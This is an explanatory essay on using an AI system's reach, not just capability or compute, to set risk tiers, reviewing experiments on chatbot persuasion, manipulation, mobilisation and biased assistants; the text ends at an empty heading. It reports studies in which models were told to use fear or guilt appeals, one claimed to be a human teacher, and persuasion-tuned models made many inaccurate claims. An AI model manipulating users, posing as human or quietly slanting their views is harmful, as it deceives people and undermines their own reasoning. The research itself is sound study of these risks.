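# Audience Reach as a Measure of Risk for Persuasive and Agentic AI

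## What does it mean to rank AI systems by reach as well as capability?

In AI governance, a system's reach is how many people it can affect and by what route. Developers and regulators already sort AI systems into classes and attach stricter duties to the higher ones, but they usually base the class on the underlying model's capability or the amount of computation used to train it. Neither measure depends on how many people use the system. The EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act do count users for some purposes.

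The question is whether AI systems should be ranked by reach as well as capability. If they were, a system could move into a stricter class without any change to the model, because of a larger audience, its place in a social network, or a new ability to organise more people. The question arises mainly for systems that change people's minds and for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

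### Risk tiers and thresholds

A risk tier is a class of AI systems that carries a fixed set of duties or safeguards. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define the tiers by expected harm and insist that companies settle the safeguards for each tier in advance. They sketch a scale from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" on which an 85% chance of fairly trivial harm or a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the trivial harm or a 5% chance of the serious harm might be unacceptable.

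That scheme needs numbers for risk in the strict sense, meaning the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international safety standard. Such numbers are still very unreliable for advanced AI, so companies and regulators use proxy measures.

Companies usually gauge a model's risk with a capability threshold, a level of ability that moves the model into a stricter tier. For example, testers might measure how much more a model helps people to make a dangerous pathogen than an internet search would. If the help passes a set level, the developer has to add safeguards before going further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework built this way. Google DeepMind's framework now has an exploratory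 level for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says this level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, possibly causing severe harm.

Regulators have relied on a compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which puts it in the stricter of two classes. This measure is appealing largely because developers can forecast it before training begins, but compute is only one source of capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms as ways to get more capability from the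 same compute, so more capable models can stay under a fixed threshold as methods improve.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter. Capability is a closer measure, and a risk threshold is the closest because it directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than some number of percentage points. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because nobody can estimate such chances well.

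They acknowledge that capability is only one of the factors that matter. Others include the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. This list covers attackers and defences but not ordinary users, which makes sense for harms where one successful attacker is enough.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have terms for what capability leaves out of risk. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide from the United Nations' disaster-reduction site, defines a hazard as a process or activity that may cause harm, exposure as the presence of people and property where the hazard can strike, and vulnerability as whatever makes them susceptible to harm. A violent earthquake under an empty desert is a severe hazard but poses almost no risk, because there are no people or property there to harm.

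*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies the same idea to AI with the equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. In its example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from any town, or vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. The paper also gives a longer version of the equation that divides by people's ability to cope and recover. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) instead adds "response" as a fourth determinant of risk.

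Definitions of "vulnerability" vary. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, defines it as exposure plus sensitivity, so the term includes the number of people in harm's way. When considering reach, it is better to treat that number separately from vulnerability.

For a persuasive chatbot, the hazard is how well it can change people's minds and in what direction. Exposure is how many people talk to it or see its output, and vulnerability is how easily those people are persuaded. Capability tiers measure the hazard, and compute thresholds estimate it less directly. A test with human volunteers partly measures vulnerability, since the result depends on who the volunteers are. But the experimenter sets exposure in advance by recruiting people and showing them the message.

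Audience size matters little in assessing the risk of a pathogen recipe, because one competent group with the recipe is enough for a disaster. It matters much more for small influences that add up. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes an assistant that slightly slants how it presents information. Each conversation seems inconsequential, and the slant becomes a concern for society only when very many people use the assistant.

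### Three senses of reach

Röttger and colleagues write that there is "no universal definition" of reach, and for their purpose define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model. That definition is sensible for a regulator who needs a countable measure, but "reach" can refer to at least three properties.

*Audience size* is the number of people who use a system or see its output in a given period. A national weather forecast has a large one. (Whether to count somebody who merely reads an AI-written article is a measurement problem of its own.)

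*Network position* is an account's place among the links of a social network, and it affects how far the account's messages travel. A village hairdresser talks to perhaps ten people a day, but a rumour that starts in the salon in the morning can reach the whole village by evening.

*Coordination capacity* is the ability to get many people, or many AI agents, to act together toward one goal. For example, a parent who runs a class group chat has an audience of thirty families and may be able to get all of them to the school gate on Friday.

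AI systems can also have one kind of reach without the others. A translation app might have 200 million users, each using it alone to read a menu or a letter. It has no place in anyone's social network and never asks its users to do anything together. An automated account might have only 300 followers, but if a dozen of them edit newspapers, they could put a story from its posts in front of a whole country. An agent that handles messages for a tenants' association of 400 households could propose a rent strike, collect pledges and follow up with hesitant tenants, even if nobody outside the buildings had heard of it. A rule based only on monthly users would single out the translation app, which is arguably the least worrying of the three.

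Audience size and network position both concern exposure, but coordination capacity is harder to classify because it is partly an ability. A laboratory could test a system's skill at organising as it tests skill at hacking, but the number of people or agents the system can call on depends on where it is deployed. Part of "reach" could therefore go on the capability axis, without a new axis.

### Persuasion, manipulation and mobilisation

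Reach multiplies influence, and different kinds of influence deserve different treatment. The definitions of persuasion and manipulation used here follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Mobilisation is getting people to act, usually together, on views they may already hold.

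King uses an everyday example to distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. One model offers facts that help someone make a good decision about their health, and another uses fear to push them into a bad one. Coercion is neither, because it takes options away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* says manipulation is commonly described as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but warns that many cases depend on their details.

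The distinction between informing people and deceiving them matters for any tier based on influence. A simple count of people influenced would treat a million people whom a popular assistant talked out of a false belief about vaccines the same as a million people it tricked. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count changes in beliefs or in actions, because a mobilisation message reminding supporters that the polls close at eight may change an election without changing anyone's opinion.

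### Counting the people changed

Once that is settled, the arithmetic is simple:

People changed = people reached × share who engage × conditional effect × share of the effect that lasts

The conditional effect is the change among people exposed to the message. If 40% of a comparison group support a policy and 45% of those who read the message do, the effect is 5 percentage points (pp), or five people in every hundred. This is a net figure, so eight may have moved toward the policy and three away from it.

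Versions of this calculation are older than chatbots. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a two-step account from political science, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They point out that most research on AI persuasion has studied only the second step. A model of public campaigns from a 2000 work by Rina Alcalay and Robert Bell, reproduced by The Communication Initiative, has twelve steps, each depending on all the earlier ones. The terms are multiplied because of this dependence, so if everybody notices a campaign but nobody understands it, the result is zero.

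Here are two imaginary systems, with round numbers invented for the purpose.

| | Broad system | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who engage | 10% | 50% |
| Conditional effect | 1 pp | 20 pp |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 50% | 50% |
| People changed | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The narrow system would score twenty times as high as the broad one on a persuasion test, but the broad system has a thousand times as many users. Neither measure shows that the broad system changes ten times as many people. That ranking also depends on how many users engage. If only 1% of the broad system's audience did, each system would change 5,000 people.

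Public health researchers have already combined reach with effectiveness to compare programmes. *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) proposes multiplying the two, using long-term results instead of short-term ones where they exist. Its invented example compares telephone calls to smokers with intensive group sessions. The calls get 80% of smokers to take part, and the sessions get 25%. After adjustments for side effects and for uneven recruitment and results across groups, the sessions still score higher, 0.078 to 0.03. But the calls score higher, 0.22 to 0.04, on how many organisations would adopt each programme and deliver it properly, and a health department would probably choose them.

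Glasgow and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that multiplying such scores is better than adding them. Their doubt applies to an index that combines different kinds of quantities. For a head count, multiplying is correct by definition, as long as each share refers to the people left over from the step before. An analyst can easily break that condition by taking the audience from a company's user figures and the effect from an experiment on paid volunteers. Those are different people, and users who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be unusually easy or unusually hard to persuade.

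Even with perfect inputs, the formula gives every person equal weight. Five thousand voters in a marginal constituency can matter more than fifty thousand scattered across safe ones, and a handful of central bankers may matter more than either. The formula also ignores stakes, so a person who switches toothpaste counts the same as one who stops taking heart medication. It leaves out timing too, and with it most of what makes coordination capacity important. Five thousand people who turn up at the same building on the same afternoon count the same as five thousand who change their minds over a year.

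The formula also counts only the people the system reaches directly, but those people can influence others. Suppose each person changed goes on to change *r* others on average, each of those changes *r* more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the final total is the original number divided by (1 − *r*). If the broad system's users never discuss it, its total stays at 50,000. If the narrow system's users are well connected and *r* is 0.9, its 5,000 also become 50,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in practice the spread slows only as it runs short of people left to convince. By then, the size of the first audience hardly matters.

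## How much does AI persuasion depend on getting people to listen?

Chen and colleagues apply a two-step account of persuasion to chatbots, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts it. The account comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In the formula for the number of people changed, receiving corresponds to the number reached and the share who engage, and accepting corresponds to the conditional effect.

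Getting people to receive a message is unusually hard for a chatbot. A television advertisement plays to whoever is in the room, but a person has to start a conversation, type replies and stay. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to talk to the model, so they show a lot about whether people accept its message but very little about whether they would receive it without being paid.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

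*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and which of eight strategies to use. They measured the effect as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

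The most persuasive commercial model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved the average rating by almost 12 points. This average doesn't show how many people changed sides, because everyone might have shifted slightly or a few people might have reversed completely.

Model size made less difference to persuasion than many people feared. Across all the models, ten times as much training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Among models that companies had refined for public use, the gain was only 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points, and the only known difference between them was post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

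The team also trained for persuasion directly by building a "reward model" that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models they tested. It raised a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama's training compute was roughly a thirteenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so a regulator who looked only at compute would miss it. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was not as small as the comparison suggests. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which has worried many commentators, added less than half a point on average.

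Prompting also affected persuasion. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. When asked for facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Nobody could check 25 claims in nine minutes, and many would have proved inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A company that tuned a chatbot only to persuade would probably get one that misinforms people, even if the company didn't intend that.

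A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion that GPT-4o had produced remained. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, but it is much easier to show someone a short text than to get them into a nine-minute conversation. If just twice as many people read the text as had the conversation, the text would change more opinions in total.

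### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video in two experiments on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In December 2024, they assigned 5,198 people to watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as it made the same case, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive, raising support by 0.36 and 0.35 points on a five-point scale. A little over half of each effect remained five weeks later. The chatbot claimed to be a human teacher in half of the conversations, but this made no difference to how persuasive it was.

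Real campaign advertisements are shorter than three minutes, so the second experiment used videos of 30 to 60 seconds. It tested a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on three issues with 5,267 participants. For counting people, the useful result is the change in the share who supported each position. The chatbot raised that share by 20.3 pp on immigration, 12.5 pp on the minimum wage and 6.0 pp on transgender people's use of restrooms. The advertisements raised it by 19.1, 9.7 and 9.8 pp, respectively. The average increase across the three issues was about 12.9 pp for both.

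Newer models have since been more persuasive than campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. On immigration, the four models in the August 2025 experiment had an average effect of 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 and 5.9 points, but a fault had blanked out the video, so the 5.9 is an adjusted figure from the researchers' earlier work.

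They attribute the change to better models, but their numbers only partly support this. The chatbots' effect on views on immigration was 20.3 percentage points in both March and August 2025. The gap opened because the video's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. The experiments used different samples, so this comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the chatbots became much more persuasive over those months. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) does report that AI is more persuasive than skilled people.

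In a further experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 pp and Grok 4 the smallest at 11.8 pp, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. The advice to use facts raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 pp but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. The best strategy therefore depends on the model, and an evaluator who tries only one prompt could badly underestimate how persuasive a system is.

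### From opinions to actions

All of these experiments measured what people said they thought. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would sign a petition. The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments and used real petitions from established organisations, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. After about seven minutes with a chatbot, participants could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and sign. The researchers counted only people who finished the whole process. The control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic, such as recycling.

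Persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the petition's sponsor 8 pence more of their bonus on average, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the sponsor when they could switch it to another charity.

Surprisingly, success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Correlations from so few points are imprecise, so a moderate link is still possible. Stronger evidence is that the fact-heavy prompt, among the best at changing attitudes, was the worst of the eight at producing signatures (16.2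 pp). Helping people plan when and how they would act did better (21.2 pp), and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best (23.7 pp).

The two effects also seem to occur in different people. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already supported it. A test that measures only changes in opinion would miss the increase in signing.

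Mobilising supporters may be easier to do at scale than persuading opponents, because a campaign group already has its supporters' email addresses and they are probably more willing than strangers to open a conversation with it. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who paid their participants about £12 an hour, suspect that the main bottleneck outside a study would be getting people to engage at all. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the same seven-minute conversation might not get someone to a demonstration.

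### Manipulation and disclosure

Manipulation might work even better than honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two health supplements. The model had the same hidden goal in two conditions. In one, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

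This table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the position that the model or the cards promoted. The percentages come from the counts and odds ratios in the paper's appendix.

| | Read cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

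The chatbot had its largest effects in finance. Among people who already leaned toward the promoted fund, 49% moved much further toward it after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. In health, the version given only a goal did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training makes it cautious about medical topics. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

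The effects on petition signing were smaller than those Hackenburg and colleagues found. On public policy, about 40% of the people who had talked to either chatbot agreed to sign, compared with 34% of the card readers. The difference is small partly because the card readers had also just seen a one-sided case. The 6 points therefore measure what conversation adds to an argument, not the effect of the argument as a whole.

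Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative techniques only in conversations about public policy. The techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model that wasn't, yet the two were about equally persuasive. One likely reason is that the effects of different techniques offset each other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, perhaps because people noticed the pressure, while conversations in which the model disparaged some other group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media tended to change more.

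These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. The counts are also not very reliable. They were made by another AI model, which agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with lay raters on only 57% of a set of harder cases. Errors like that would make any real link harder to detect. And in health, the manipulative version was clearly more persuasive. So the finding shows that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to predict how many people a model will influence, but not that manipulation is useless.

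Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them might protect them better than restricting the phrases it uses. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a label that identified the chatbot as AI with a notice that it was trying to persuade. The notice reduced persuasion. The label added little information, since 98% of the people who never saw it already knew they were talking to a chatbot. About a fifth of those who got the notice could not correctly recall it afterwards, so a more prominent notice might reduce persuasion further.

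Warnings and labels did less to deter shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product after a chatbot had promoted it. When the researchers warned participants and labelled the products, 55.5% did, a drop that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim made it much less effective, with 40.7% choosing a sponsored product.

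### What it costs to get a listener

To find out what it costs to get people to listen, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements in February 2025 on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements invited people to chat with an AI about immigration and reached 14,523 accounts. Of these, 650 clicked and 55 wrote at least one message to the chatbot, fewer than four in every thousand accounts reached.

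The advertisements cost $199.74, and running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, so each conversation cost $3.68. The researchers then assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 pp, their estimate from the first experiment a month later. That means one person persuaded for every twenty conversations:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74 per person persuaded

They call this the cost of a vote, which is generous, because somebody who changes their mind about college tuition may well vote as before. (The paper's appendix gives a lasting effect nearer 7 pp for that question. Using it would lower all the estimates by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.)

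Next they offered $1 to anyone who would have a conversation. This produced 102 conversations with at least one message from the user, at $2.64 each, or $53 per person persuaded. But the user wrote nothing in 59% of all conversations, and of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73 wrote two or more messages. Counting only those 73 would bring the cost back up to about $73 per person persuaded.

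Listeners were cheapest to recruit on Prolific, where a conversation cost $2.39 including the participant's fee, or $48 per person persuaded. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading one in twenty would yield at most 5,500 people.

The benchmark was a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. The researchers reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05 because people at home watch advertisements less attentively than paid participants do. The advertisement therefore costs $100 per person persuaded ($0.05 ÷ 0.0005), so the chatbot looks cheaper by every method of recruitment. But the chatbot is much harder to scale. YouTube estimated that a month's campaign could reach 42 million people, enough to persuade 21,000. To get 57,000 from the paid Meta advertisement,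 a campaign would have to show it to 130 million adults, about half of the country's adult population.

The researchers assumed the same conditional effect for the chatbot on Prolific and the one behind the Meta advertisement, but got upper limits of 5,500 and 57,000 people, respectively. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

### The assumption that decides the ranking

The result of that comparison depends almost entirely on the cut from 5 pp to 0.05 pp. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect in a survey experiment would survive in a real YouTube campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all.

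Field experiments often find that real campaigns barely persuade anyone, and experts tend to overestimate how well persuasive messages work. This is a reason to be pessimistic about the persuasive effect of both advertisements and chatbots.

Chen and colleagues do not publish a version with the other guesses, but one can be calculated from their figures. If each showing costs 5 cents and the full effect is 5 percentage points, the cost per person persuaded is one dollar divided by the share of the effect that remains.

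| Share of the effect that survives | Effect of the advertisement | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest guess) | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| 14% (median guess) | 0.7 pp | $7 |
| 60% (highest guess) | 3 pp | $1.67 |

With the median guess, the advertisement costs about $7 per person persuaded and the ranking reverses. The advertisement becomes cheaper than the unpaid Meta recruitment once 1.4% of its effect survives, and cheaper than Prolific at 2.1%, both well below the median guess. According to data from Google, a thousand showings cost $2.70 to $8.10, not $50. At those prices, the advertisement would cost $5 to $16 per person persuaded even if only 1% of its effect survived.

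There is a case for discounting the chatbot's effect less than the advertisement's. Part of the advertisement's discount covers people who look away, but a person who has typed a reply to a chatbot has at least read something, and the recruitment costs already account for everyone who ignored the invitation. Still, counting 100% of the chatbot's effect is too high. Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people from Prolific engaged more willingly than people from Meta. If only 14% of the effect survived, even the Prolific conversations would cost about $341 per person persuaded.

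More persuasive models would not make the chatbot as cost-effective as the $7 advertisement. To match it at Prolific's prices, a conversation would need a lasting effect of about 33 pp, which is more than the immediate effect on political opinions or petition signing in any of the experiments above. In the 2026 comparison, chatbots were 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as campaign videos, but here they cost seven to ten times as much per person persuaded. Cheaper models would not help much either, since running the model accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68 and finding the listener accounted for the rest. An assistant that people already use would avoid most of that cost.

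The $7 figure is uncertain. It relies on experts' guesses about an effect one day after viewing, but the calculation applies their answer to an effect that had already faded for a month. The safest conclusion is that nobody knows whether chatbots or advertisements were the cheaper way to persuade voters in 2025. Chen and colleagues' point about scale is better supported, because it gets stronger as the advertisement's effect grows. If the experts' median guess is right, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 people instead of 21,000.

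*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay Ben Tappin published in December 2025, argues that differences in total impact come mostly from exposure. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. The numbers here fit that pattern. In November 2025, the most persuasive model had about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive, while YouTube's potential audience was about 380 times the size of Prolific's.

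### Conversations without payment

The unpaid Meta advertisement showed how few strangers will talk to a campaign's chatbot, but the researchers did not measure whether those 55 conversations changed anyone's mind. An experiment on Reddit measured both how many people would talk to a chatbot and whether the conversations had an effect. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven communities. They invited 7,393 people whose comments had just been removed for being toxic to have an unpaid conversation with a chatbot about how they behave online.

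About 12% agreed to take part. The rate was 20% for a blunt invitation that mentioned the removed comment and 9% for a gentler one. The overall rate is roughly thirty times the response rate for the unpaid Meta advertisement, although agreeing to take part is easier than writing a message. The invitation also came from moderators who had power over these people, and it concerned something they had just done, whereas a stranger with a political cause has neither advantage.

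The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, but in the gentler version 34% of participants reflected on their own behaviour, while 11% were hostile. Several thanked the bot for its advice or said they would try to do better. Foote and colleagues then tracked everyone's posts for the next four weeks. They found no significant difference in toxic behaviour between the people who had talked to a chatbot and a control group who had agreed to take part but never got the chance.

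This is weak evidence about current systems, because the experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. A habit of insulting strangers may also be harder to change than an opinion on college tuition. But the result suggests that what people say at the end of a good conversation may not predict what they will do. Participants with a more hostile history were also less likely to have a constructive conversation, so the chatbots may have worked best on people who had little to change.

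## What changes when an assistant already has millions of users?

A campaign with its own chatbot has to find and pay for every user. ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular assistants already have an audience, because people use them every day for other purposes. If one of these assistants favored one side, the bias would reach millions of people without anyone buying an advertisement, and perhaps without anyone intending it.

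### The risk from ordinary use

Röttger and colleagues argue for counting users because this kind of slant has small effects on individual beliefs that gradually add up across a large audience. Any reasonably competent language model can be biased, so the model doesn't have to be near the frontier of capability. The harm comes from people using the model normally and requires no attacker.

A model that argued against AI regulation whenever someone asked about it might sway some of its users. A model could also reinforce gender stereotypes through the stories it writes. One that mostly reflects American norms could make other cultures more alike and work less well for groups that its training data barely covers. A model that gave misleading answers about climate change could leave some users with misconceptions.

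Röttger and colleagues concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so these harms are probably less severe than those from a model that can help make weapons. But they think the harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", because so many people already use the models. Such harms can still matter for risk tiers, because on the scale that Caputo and colleagues sketched, a fairly trivial harm becomes unacceptable once it is nearly certain.

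The four examples are hypothetical, though, and "almost certainly" is a judgement based on wide use. The argument works only if assistants change opinions while giving ordinary help and those changes don't cancel out.

### Opinions that shift without an argument

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people pick up a model's bias while using it to find information. In the study, 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, chatted with GPT-3.5 to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The researchers secretly gave some participants a liberal version of the model, some a conservative version and some a neutral one. Most people used it like a search engine. About 81% of the opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of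 participants wanted the model's opinion.

Their views moved anyway. On topics liberals usually support, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a shift to the right in both parties, compared with the neutral version. On topics conservatives usually support, the liberal version more than doubled the odds of a shift to the left. (These odds come from the paper's regression coefficients.) The liberal version had no extra effect on topics liberals usually support, probably because the neutral version, which was meant as a control, had already moved both parties to the left on them.

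In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services and asked the model for feedback. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans' services 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. People who noticed the bias were no less affected by it, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

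These results probably overstate the effect a commercial assistant would have. The researchers told the model which position to take on each topic, and they measured opinions immediately after a single session. Most participants also had no firm view on the topics. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used a more familiar subject, defence spending, and found more mixed results. Moderates and slightly conservative participants tended to move toward the chatbot's position, but some people whose values clashed with those the chatbot expressed moved away from it.

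A writing tool can influence people who never ask it a question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected what they wrote, as judged by 500 other people, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

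Researchers at Cornell University followed this up with experiments on autocomplete suggestions about issues such as the death penalty. The experiments had 2,582 participants, according to PsyPost. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reported that people who saw biased suggestions shifted their attitudes toward the AI's position, even if they never used the suggested text. Most didn't notice any bias, and warning them before or after the task didn't help.

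The tool's slant can also pass into public debate. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned those views into paragraphs. Participants could edit each paragraph until it matched their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, usually by just a few words. If a popular assistant made its users' letters to their representatives slightly more moderate or angrier, few people would correct it.

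A biased AI can shift even simple visual judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it about a third of the time. Using the AI also made their own judgements more biased.

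Together, these experiments are good evidence that assistants can change opinions without arguing openly, but weaker evidence for the gradual build-up that Röttger and colleagues describe. A real assistant's slant is probably much milder than those in these studies, and people would encounter it over months, alongside news, friends and other sources. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or people could learn to discount the slant.

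### How many people ask about politics

About half of US adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Only 13% get news from chatbots, but 60% read the AI summaries above search results, so many people get AI answers without deciding to consult a chatbot.

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots, but across a huge number of conversations it still adds up to a lot. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. The collections are not representative, since they include conversations that people chose to share and others from a site for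 comparing models. Zu also cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If 1% of those were political, that would be 180 million messages a week.

Far fewer people want help choosing a candidate. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable using one to decide how to vote in the midterms. Undecided voters, who might be the easiest to sway, also seem harder to reach this way. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that only 9% of them were likely to use a chatbot for political information, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans.

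People's answers to a poll may not match what they do when an election arrives. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

A rough calculation shows why even a small slant could matter. The 13% who get news from chatbots are about 34 million people. If slanted answers changed the minds of one in a thousand, an invented rate, that would be 34,000 people. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign with paid recruitment on Meta could persuade at most 57,000 people, assuming an effect fifty times as large. However, those 34 million people use several assistants, which may not lean the same way.

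### Two faults that reached everyone at once

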